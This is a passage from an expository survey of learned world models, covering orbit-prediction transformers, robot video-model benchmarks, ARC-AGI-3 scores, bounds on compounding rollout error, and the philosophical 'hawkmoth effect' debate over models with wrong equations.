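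Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models orbits of 450 points, with the force strength marked at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though Newton's law appears many times in textbooks in the training data. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

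### Seven thousand bins and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that this transformer failed to learn Newton's law, but attribute the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Their first criticism is that the network begins with an unrelated random code for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. They checked how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this ordering. The best linear map from its codes to position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit passed through this map came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately compute the distance between two bodies, or the force, which depends on the square of that distance.

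More data improves the map and more bins make it worse. In small tests on sine waves, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training positions. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network can instead predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked worse, as did Liu and colleagues when they trained on perfect histories. Small errors fed back into the network, and the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better than bins at every amount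 of data they tried.

Even then the network did not represent forces well. Liu and colleagues used *linear probes* to examine what it did represent. These probes test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values reproduces some quantity. The researchers varied how many past positions the network could see. With a hundred, the probes recovered the length, width and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the long-memory network Keplerian and the short-memory one Newtonian.

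The reason two positions favour the force is visible in the arithmetic. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. Any accurate predictor with this input has to compute something close to the acceleration. Limiting the network's memory to two positions therefore leaves it much less to discover.

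The reply's two-position network also works only because every sun in its data has the same mass. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls on it. The network would need at least a third position to work out an acceleration, and from that the pull. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the sun tenfold, so a two-position network could not have predicted their orbits accurately. The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but not that the same approach would have worked on the original data.

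A linear probe shows only that a quantity is present inside a network, whereas the earlier fine-tuning tests measured whether the network would use that quantity when it learns a new task.

The two teams agree on the main point more than their papers' titles suggest. Liu and colleagues found that a network can predict accurately without learning the law. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a hundred positions averages out noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one without forces, which would be the wrong choice for the spacecraft. Just after a burn, the last two positions already reflect the new speed, while almost all of the last hundred lie on the old circle. Neither team tested a burn, though Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike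 its training data.

### A walker on a slippery floor

Planetary motion is an unusually simple case. A walking robot's next step depends on contact and friction, which are harder to observe than a planet's position. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, propose a version of the Kepler–Newton distinction for such systems. A *kinematic* description of motion uses only positions, velocities and accelerations. A *dynamic* description includes what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact. They argue that learned models continue movements kinematically, without accounting for the forces.

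They tested this on Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model, using a simulated two-legged walker. Their measure compares each predicted step with a simple extrapolation of the step before:

average of ‖xₜ₊₁ − kin(xₜ)‖²,

where x is the height and vertical speed of the walker's body, and kin(x) is the next state if the speed stays constant. They varied the friction of the floor from a tenth of its normal value to 1.7 times that value. At each setting they gave the model five real observations and let it predict the rest of a 64-step rollout, which covers 1.6 seconds.

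In the real simulation, lowering friction from half its normal level to a tenth cut the walker's average reward from about 650 to about 200. Each halving of friction also raised the measure of departure from constant speed by about 16%. In the model's rollouts, it changed the measure by less than 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model did respond when the researchers added noise to the walker's joint readings.

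The word "kinematic" is slightly misleading here, because the predicted body's departures from constant speed were about 30 times larger than in the simulator over 64 steps. The evidence for the diagnosis is that these departures did not change with friction.

An obvious explanation, unrelated to kinematics, is that the model had trained only at normal friction and so could not have learned what friction does. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another copy on floors spanning the full range of friction. Its rollouts still changed little, by about 2% each time friction was halved, compared with 8% in the simulator. But with 20 rollouts per setting, the difference between 2% and 8% could be due to chance.

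A bigger problem is that five observations cover an eighth of a second, less than one full stride. If the foot has not slipped yet, they contain no evidence that the floor is slippery. Even a model with perfect physics would then make the same prediction for every floor, because it would be uncertain about the state rather than wrong about the dynamics. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing the model more steps or giving it the friction directly. Another of their findings is harder to explain by a lack of information. In the simulator, departures from constant speed spike at each footfall, but the model's rollouts are smooth after the first step or two, even at normal friction, so they seem to miss the moments when the foot hits the ground.

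This is one model of one simulated body. But the same weakness at points of contact appears in much larger models of real robots.

### Robot arms and the objects they move

A video model can convincingly show a robot picking up a piece of fruit when the real gripper closed on nothing. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to catch such errors by comparing predicted video with what really happened. Its 335 recordings show two kinds of robot and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts. Each model receives the first image and the exact actions that followed, and must predict the video. In the recordings with human operators, about 40% of the attempts fail, twice the share in the training data for the main robot.

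Two of the benchmark's four scores matter most here. For the *outcome* score, a vision-language model checks the last frame of each attempt against a description of the real result, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. The *position* score measures whether the arm and the objects stay near their real places throughout. People who compared pairs of videos agreed with the benchmark's scores about 90% of the time. These are the results for five models on the main robot, out of 100:

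| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |

About 60% of the attempts succeed, so a model that always predicted success, and whose videos were otherwise right, would get an outcome score of roughly 60 or more. Over whole episodes, the best model barely reaches that score.

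Every model tested predicted the arm's position better than the object's, and the same gap appeared on every robot and on human hands. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one drawer task, the predicted arm tracked the real one closely, but the predicted video showed the drawer still open after the real robot had closed it.

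The gap fits the kinematic diagnosis. The commands largely determine where the arm will go, so a model can draw it correctly without any physics beyond the geometry of the joints. Where the fruit goes depends on grip, weight and friction. But objects are also smaller than arms, which makes them harder to draw in the right place. Duan and colleagues found that the models did fairly well at pouring water, which is physically complicated but involves a large cup, and GE-Sim 2.0 did worst at picking fruit. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of drawing small objects rather than from missing physics.

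*WorldOracle* gives an example of a missed grasp that becomes a success in the model's prediction, but does not report how often this happens. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the rate for other models in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A released model rated 79% of 484 such failures from one set of simulated tasks as likely successes. Given one success and one failure, it rated the success higher about half the time, no better than chance. On a real arm moving a cup, a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced a success-like prediction for 27 of 30 failures. Retraining on failures reduces these rates.

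The same released model can also be too pessimistic. On another set of simulated tasks, it rated 99.7% of successes as failures and just 2.5% of failures as likely successes. On both sets, its ratings barely depended on whether the actions worked. Yet the robot completed about 98% of these tasks when it acted on the same network's outputs. The network had learned good actions from demonstrations and could repeat them without being able to predict what bad ones would do.

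Learned models can also mispredict the effect of a change in the scene. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot control programs inside seven learned models and in the simulators the models were meant to imitate. They picked pairs of nearly identical scenes where a program's real success rate dropped from one scene to the other, for example because a basket had moved. In 95.2% of the comparisons in one simulator, the learned model understated the drop. Like the walker's model with friction, these models responded too little to conditions that determined the outcome.

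Such errors matter for planning only if they change which plan the planner chooses. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed failed plans from a robot that moves a cube. They restored the simulator to the moment of decision and tried other plans that the planner had considered. In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 centimetres from the goal, and another would have brought it within 1.5 centimetres. The model ranked the worse outcome higher even when the researchers gave it images of both actual outcomes, so it represented them badly. In another case, it ranked the actual outcomes correctly but had predicted them incorrectly.

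Zeng and colleagues then trained a version with several extra objectives, including one that made its internal states encode the true positions of the robot and the cube. Planning success on the cube task rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. On a simpler arm-reaching task, the internal states also matched the physical states more closely, but planning success stayed at 82%. Making a model's physics more accurate helps when errors in the physics are causing plans to fail. The extra training used exact positions from a simulator, which the builders of a real robot would have to measure.

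### Unfamiliar rules in small games

Most of the models so far learned from recordings and had no chance to test their guesses. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles launched in March 2026, gives an agent that chance. As Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes it, each environment comes with no stated rules and no stated goal. The agent has to act, watch what changes, and work out both. At launch, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. The scores then rose quickly:

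| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup is the software that passes the puzzle to the model and the model's moves back. At least in July, the gap between the two columns came largely from a difference in memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material. An agent that has worked out that red tiles are deadly needs to remember it. François Chollet, who devised the test, considers general settings fair if any customer can use them, but not software built around the puzzles. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra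 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep, so the model had some memory when it scored 62.7% that month.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Developers outside the largest companies have shown this ability too. The winner of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% with an open-source program that runs offline.

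These results count against any broad claim that AI systems can only continue patterns they have already seen. An agent that solves an unfamiliar game has found rules that nobody told it and used them to choose actions. The orbit transformer did neither, but it was a small network trained to predict positions, and it could not write down a guess and test it. Its failure is weak evidence about what a game-solving agent would do with the same data.

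Results from these games may not carry over to physics. ARC Prize itself cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, an agent that presses a button and sees a block move three squares has measured the effect exactly, and will see the same effect next time in the same position. The game's rules are also short enough for a person to discover, so the true dynamics are almost certainly among the hypotheses the agent can consider. A mistake in a game wastes only a few moves, whereas a robot testing its brakes at 8 m/s might be destroyed.

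Measurement is probably the largest difference between solving ARC-AGI-3 and discovering physical laws. Suppose an agent is trying to learn whether a force falls with the square or the cube of distance. If it can only experiment between 1 metre and 1.1 metres, the two laws, matched at 1 metre, differ by at most about 10%, and with a noisy sensor the agent might not be able to tell them apart. At 10 metres they differ tenfold. A simulator with an invented force law, a noisy sensor and a limited range for experiments would test whether the skill that solves ARC-AGI-3 carries over. The agent would have to predict the force at distances outside that range.

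## How small errors add up over a long plan

The orbit predictions that ended with a planet falling into the sun failed because of *compounding error*. In a rollout, the model makes each prediction from its previous one, so the second prediction starts from a slightly wrong state and the third from a worse one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that even a locally accurate model can fail over a long horizon for this reason.

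The drift can also carry the model's predictions outside its training data. Suppose a robot's model is trained only on drives within 20 centimetres of a corridor's centre line, and is off by at most 1 centimetre per step there. If the errors all point the same way, a rollout that starts on the centre line leaves the recorded strip after about 20 steps, though the real robot may still be in the middle of the corridor. After that, the 1-centimetre limit may not hold, because nobody has measured the model's error near the walls.

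### How far the predicted state can drift

The one-step error ε and the *stretch factor* L limit the drift. L, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states under the same action.

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. The next step starts from the wrong state, which contributes an error of at most L·eₖ. Even from the true state the model would be off by up to ε. So

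eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

If the starting state is exact, the error is at most ε after one step and ε + Lε after two. After H steps,

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version for random transitions, which measures the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the bound gives:

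| Stretch factor L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). A ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves like this. When L is 1, each error stays the same size, as when a coasting robot stays a centimetre ahead of its predicted position. When L is above 1, errors grow with each step, so the earliest ones come to dominate the total, much as a small tilt grows in a broom balanced on one hand. The corridor robot will not actually end up 1.4 kilometres from its predicted position, but a bound that large provides no useful guarantee about where it will be at step 100.

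The derivation requires ε to bound the model's error at every state the real robot passes through. If the plan uses actions unlike the recorded ones, the error may be much larger than ε, as it was for the braking robot at 8 m/s. The same argument works with the stretch factor of the true dynamics instead of the model's, but then ε must bound the error at the predicted states, including those near the walls.

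### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner compares rewards, so what matters to it is the error in a plan's predicted value. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the standard bound on this error, the *simulation lemma*. It doesn't need a distance between states. It measures one-step error by *total variation* δ, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a skid has a true probability of 31% and the model gives it 30%, δ is 0.01. (Kearns and Singh limited the error in each transition probability separately, and later versions limit the total.)

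Assume that the model has the rewards right, that they lie between 0 and 1, and that the plan is a fixed policy. Its value is then at most 1/(1 − γ). Let D be the largest gap, over all starting states, between the policy's true and predicted values. The first reward is the same in both. After that, the model may have moved a share δ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, which changes the value by at most δ/(1 − γ). From whatever state comes next, the prediction is again off by up to D. Both errors come one step later, so the discount factor multiplies them:

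D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this classic form overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh δ of the whole probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 the model has misplaced more than all of it after 100 steps. They instead tracked the overlap, the probability on which the model and the truth still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps, and the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Adding these up with their discounts gives

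Σ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

For δ = 0.01, the two forms compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible value | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

With Dreamer's discount factor, used in the last row, the classic bound is more than three times the highest value any plan could have, so it rules nothing out.

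Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the tight form exactly, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 per step forever, but the model wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the predicted value is 50.3. The error is just as large when a model leaves out a real 1% risk of breakdown and predicts 100 for a plan worth about 50.

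For a plan of H steps with no discounting, the bound becomes H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.44 out of 10 for ten steps and 36.6 out of 100 for a hundred steps. For short plans, it is close to δH²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error.

The loss from choosing a plan with the model can be twice the error in evaluating a single plan, because the model may underrate the best plan by the full bound and overrate the chosen one by the same amount. If the model places 99% of the probability correctly at every step, the loss at γ = 0.9 is at most 1.65 out of 10, which a builder might accept. At γ = 0.99 it is at most 99.5 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a safe planning horizon.

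### When errors cancel or die out

These figures assume that every error is as large as possible, hits the most valuable states and points the same way. Jamieson, in a 2026 university lecture, gives the simulation lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound, which makes it easier to see what happens otherwise. Written as a sum, it is

true value − predicted value = γ Σ γᵗ × (average of g at step t of the model's rollouts),

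where g(s, a) = Σ (T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′). Here T̂ is the learned model and V(s′) is the policy's true value from state s′. Since g can be positive or negative, an optimistic error at one step can cancel a pessimistic error at another. And if the model only confuses states of equal value, such as two positions a centimetre apart in a wide corridor, g is zero and the mistake costs nothing.

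Random errors partly cancel. With a stretch factor of 1, a hundred 1-centimetre errors that independently point forwards or backwards typically add up to about 10 centimetres, rather than the metre they would reach if they all pointed the same way. Structural errors are less likely to cancel. A straight line fitted to a curve is too low across a range of speeds, so a rollout that stays in that range has an error in the same direction at every step.

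Errors also shrink over time if the system can recover. If the broken machine has a 10% chance per step of restarting, the model's false 1% breakdown risk lowers the predicted value at γ = 0.99 from 100 to 91.7. That is an error of 8.3, compared with 49.7 if the machine never restarts.

The equivalent for distances is a stretch factor below 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves, for deterministic transitions, that the error in value is at most a constant times

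γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γη)),

where η is the stretch factor of the model when the policy chooses the actions, and the constant depends on how sharply rewards and actions change with the state. At γ = 0.99, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 makes this expression about 50 times smaller. The policy itself can supply the damping. A robot that always steers back towards the centre line shrinks any sideways error, whereas a fixed list of steering commands leaves the error in place or lets it grow.

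### Training on longer predictions

Planners use a model to predict many steps ahead, but the model is usually trained to minimise its error over a single step. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the result directly, so its predictions are never fed back in as inputs. A smaller change is to keep the one-step model but train it on its own rollouts, penalising the error at every step.

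Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when each option is best for linear systems. If the model sees the full state and has plenty of data, ordinary one-step training is at least as accurate as training a one-step model on rollouts, which is at least as accurate as the direct model. Training on rollouts adds several steps' worth of noise to the target, and the direct model has to learn separate parameters for every step of the horizon.

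When a model observes only part of the state, or observes it through a noisy sensor, applying a one-step forecast repeatedly is less accurate than forecasting the later step directly, and more data doesn't change that. Suppose a quantity shrinks by 10% per step on average, and half the variation in the sensor's readings is noise. The best one-step forecast multiplies the reading by 0.5 to allow for the noise and by 0.9 for the shrinkage, or 0.45 in total. Applying this forecast five times multiplies the reading by 0.45⁵, or about 0.018. But the noise should be discounted only once, so the correct factor for five steps is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295. The repeated forecast is 16 times too small, even though each step uses the best one-step model.

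In a partly observed system that Somalwar and colleagues simulated, only the controller built from the direct model kept the system stable. In a fully observed system, the direct model predicted worse than the rollout-trained one but controlled better, so better prediction does not always mean better control. The comparison covers only models that predict from the latest observation alone. A model with memory can average out sensor noise, which removes some of the reason for multi-step training.

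Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, tested rollout training on planners that work from images. Their model, SALT, multiplies the latent state by a matrix that depends on the action, then adds a vector that also depends on the action. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the new errors at each step, and A₂ and A₃ are the matrices for the second and third actions, the error after three steps is exactly

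ε₃ + A₃ε₂ + A₃A₂ε₁.

This is the stretch-factor sum with matrices in place of L, so it also records the direction of each error. Zhang and colleagues compared SALT with LeWM, a more flexible network, on four simulated tasks. These are the average success rates:

| Training | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8% | 92.7% |

SALT was trained on rollouts, while the standard LeWM was trained on one-step predictions. SALT beat the standard LeWM on every task, even though its one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times as high, so selecting the model with the lower one-step error would have given the worse planner.

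It is less clear that slower error growth explains the improvement. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, SALT's rollout error was higher than LeWM's for the first four steps and lower after that. The planner looked only five steps ahead, and the two success rates were almost the same, 88.0% and 87.3%. The largest gain in success rate, from 67.3% to 94.0%, came on a cube-moving task where the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the rollout error does not fully explain the difference.

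The difference between the two models' results fits the theory for linear systems. SALT predicts from a single image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, while LeWM also uses a short history, so rollout training should help SALT more. But Zhang and colleagues evaluated only one trained model per method on each task, so LeWM's five-point drop may be partly due to chance.

Fairly long rollouts can be useful when the model is trained to run on its own predictions. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot policies on imagined rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and the 50-step rollouts produced the best policy. The benefit of the extra practice evidently outweighed the harm from the extra error, at least up to 50 steps.

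### When the state is a graph

Some environments are easier to describe as a network than as a list of numbers. For a group of warehouse robots, each node could hold one robot's position and each edge could link two robots that are in radio contact. A model of this network has to predict both positions and contacts, and errors in one can cause errors in the other. If the model gets a robot's position wrong, it can wrongly predict that the robot is out of contact. It then leaves out a message that would have affected the robot's movement, so it gets the next position wrong too.

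Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, extend the stretch-factor bound to this case. If x is the error in the nodes and y the error in the edges, then after one more step

new x ≤ L·x + P·y + ε₁,
new y ≤ Q·x + M·y + ε₂,

where L and M are the stretch factors within nodes and within edges, and P and Q measure how strongly each kind of error causes the other. The long-run growth factor of this bound is

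½ [L + M + √((L − M)² + 4PQ)].

If L and M are both 0.9, each error would die out on its own. But if P and Q are both 0.2, the combined growth factor is 1.1, and the bound grows by 10% a step. Song and Cai report that the combined factor exceeded both L and M in all 108 models they trained on changing networks, but the formula guarantees this whenever P and Q are positive. Their comparison of training data is better evidence that changing edges matter. On networks with changing edges, models trained on such networks had about 11 times less error after 32 steps than models trained on fixed edges.

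With fixed edges, a basic graph network's mean squared error on networks with a few highly connected hubs grew from 0.59 after one step to 248 after eight and 3.5 billion after sixteen. Other designs stayed accurate on the same networks, even where the bound allowed enormous errors. Across the models that ran successfully, the estimated growth factor averaged 8.7 for nodes in a chain and 225 for a fully connected network, yet the median error after 32 steps was lower in the fully connected network (0.00017 against 0.00050). When Song and Cai disturbed the nodes in these fixed networks, the disturbance quickly faded, so errors in most of the models did not grow as much as the bound allowed.

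A small stretch factor is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that predicts the same next state for every input has a stretch factor of zero. Limiting the stretch of the basic network cut the number of runs that blew up from 10 of 21 to 4, but left a median error of 0.36. Song and Cai's method also trains on rollouts and gives extra weight to well-connected nodes. None of its 21 runs blew up, and its median error was 0.00027. A standard message-passing network with none of these additions did about as well.

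Stable predictions did not improve results on simulated networks of AI agents and their tools. As the horizon grew from 1 step to 20, the success rate with Song and Cai's method fell from 49% to 42%. The success rate with a simple model that ignored the network was also 42% at 20 steps.

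## Wrong equations compared with wrong starting points

A planner whose predictions drift can assign probabilities to many possible futures instead of predicting one. A robot that can't tell whether it will stop 2 or 4 metres from a wall can still choose sensibly if it knows the chance of each. This works well when the equations are right and only the starting state is uncertain. Philosophers and climate modellers have long disputed whether it also works when the equations are wrong, and their dispute centres on a story about fish in a pond.

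### Two apprentices and a pond

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world and can compute everything that follows. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives the demon two apprentices with the same unlimited computing power. The senior apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the starting state only approximately. The freshman has the same imperfect measurements, and his equations are also slightly wrong.

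They have to predict x, the density of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it can hold. The freshman uses a well-known equation called the logistic map:

next week's x = 4x(1 − x).

The true rule is

next week's x = (1 − ε) · 4x(1 − x) + ε · (16/5) · x(1 − 2x² + x³), with ε = 0.1.

The two rules are more alike than they look. If L is the freshman's prediction, 4x(1 − x), the true rule simplifies to L − 0.02·L(1 − L), so his prediction for the next week is never off by more than 0.005.

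The table covers eight weeks at the pond. The middle column uses the correct equation with a starting density that is off by 0.002. The last column uses the correct starting density with the freshman's equation.

| Week | True map from 0.2 | True map from 0.202 | Freshman's map from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.289 |
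| 4 | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.370 | 0.104 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.367 | 0.402 |

By week 8 both predictions are useless and have gone wrong in almost the same way, so someone who saw only one of them could not tell whether the error came from the starting state or the equation.

The middle column shows *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, popularly called the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. This is the best-known feature of *chaos*, but it doesn't make a system chaotic on its own. Mayo-Wilson (2015) points out in *Structural Chaos* that repeatedly doubling a number also drives nearby starting values apart, and nobody would call that chaotic. In a chaotic system like the pond, the state also stays within limits and keeps folding back over the same range, so trajectories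 that start in one small region eventually spread across the whole range.

### Running many starting points forward

The senior apprentice can deal with chaos by estimating probabilities. Suppose she measures the density as 0.2, give or take 0.0002. She picks many starting points in that range, runs each through the true map, and uses the share that lands in a region as the probability that the density will be there. Forecasters call this collection of runs an *ensemble*. At week 8 her runs lie between 0.89 and 0.96, and the real density is 0.93. Further ahead, the runs spread over the whole range of densities and she learns little from them, but if her starting points reflect her real uncertainty, events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

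The freshman does the same with his map. At week 8 his runs lie between 0.34 and 0.47, so he gives the true outcome no chance. If the fish suffocate above 0.8 unless someone hires a pump, he will see no reason to hire one. Varying the starting points does not protect him, because every run uses the same wrong equation.

Frigg and colleagues simulated this comparison with 1,024 starting points. The apprentices' forecasts overlapped fairly well at two and four weeks but not at all at eight. The researchers then repeated the comparison for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At week 8, the freshman's probabilities roughly matched the senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first run.

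A worse sensor would have made the freshman's forecast less misleading. With an uncertainty of 0.002 instead of 0.0002, his runs at week 8 would range from nearly 0 to 0.94, which barely includes the true value. An error in the equations does the most harm when the starting state is known so accurately that the forecast looks precise.

### The casino

The freshman opens a casino anyway. He divides the range of densities into 32 equal slots and takes bets on which slot the pond's density will fall in four weeks later, a lead time at which his forecasts still look good. A winning £1 bet returns £1/p, where p is the probability he assigned to that slot. These odds would be fair if his probabilities were right.

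At these odds, he can lose much more by underrating a slot than he can gain by overrating one. If he gives a slot a 1% chance and the real chance is 20%, he loses £19 on average for each £1 bet on it. If he overrates a slot, the most he can gain is the £1. Such errors can arise within four weeks. From a start of 0.2, all his runs end in the slot from about 0.81 to 0.84, while the real density of 0.79 is in the slot below.

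Nine gamblers who knew nothing about fish started with £1,000 each. Each always staked a tenth of their money on slots whose probability, by the freshman's odds, fell in a particular band, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 different starting distributions. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40.

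Frigg and colleagues also tried a repair in which the freshman never sets odds as though an event had less than a 5% chance. Only two of the seven winners then still win. With a floor of 10%, one does, and with a floor of 20%, none. But the resulting numbers are no longer probabilities. With the 20% floor, an event he considers 95% likely keeps its 95% and its opposite gets 20%, so the two add up to 115%. A planner can't use these numbers to compute an expected reward in the ordinary way, and Frigg and colleagues leave open what it should do with them. The freshman also needs some idea of how wrong his map is before he can choose the floor.

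Averaging over many models, which seems the more natural remedy, would help if one of them were right. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, which applies decision theory to climate policy, distinguishes uncertainty about which model in a set is correct from uncertainty about whether any of them is adequate. Averaging deals only with the first. Frigg and colleagues add that nobody can list all the possible models of a pond or say what weight each deserves. The earlier agent that was sure a fair coin must be biased had the same problem, but with two hypotheses instead of infinitely many.

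### From a wrong equation to a bad decision

Frigg and colleagues believe that the freshman's trouble is common. The *hawkmoth effect*, a name that Erica Thompson coined to go with the butterfly effect, is the supposed tendency of small errors in a model's equations to ruin its forecasts. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's equations differ from the true ones.
2. Systems of this kind are usually structurally unstable, meaning that a small change in the equations can change the whole pattern of behaviour.
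3. So the probabilities computed from the model are unreliable.
4. So decisions based on them will be bad.

Nobody in the dispute denies that models have wrong equations. In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) reconstructs the argument as it applies to climate models and calls this step uncontroversial.

**Are most systems structurally unstable?** Two maps f and g are *topologically conjugate* if a continuous, reversible relabelling h of the states turns one into the other, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). A system is *structurally stable* if every system with close enough equations is conjugate to it. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues take this as a sign that structural instability is normal, though they acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that it makes forecasts go wrong.

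Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that Smale's theorem doesn't establish how common instability is. It concerns which systems lie near which others, and this doesn't determine how many there are. For example, there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every point on the line, yet the rationals have a total length of zero. Lam agrees that the theorem doesn't show how many systems are unstable, and adds that it is compatible with whole classes of climate models being stable. But the theorem does rule out assuming stability without an argument.

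The weakest step in the argument is the claim that instability makes probabilities unreliable. A frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable, because with any friction at all it eventually stops, and no relabelling can turn endless swinging into swinging that stops. But if friction takes 0.01% off each swing, someone who ignores it will be only about 1% out after a hundred swings. Nabergall and colleagues give the solar system as a real example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers predict very well. They say instability means only that a nearby model isn't guaranteed to stay close. It doesn't imply that the error will be large or grow fast, or that most nearby models will have it.

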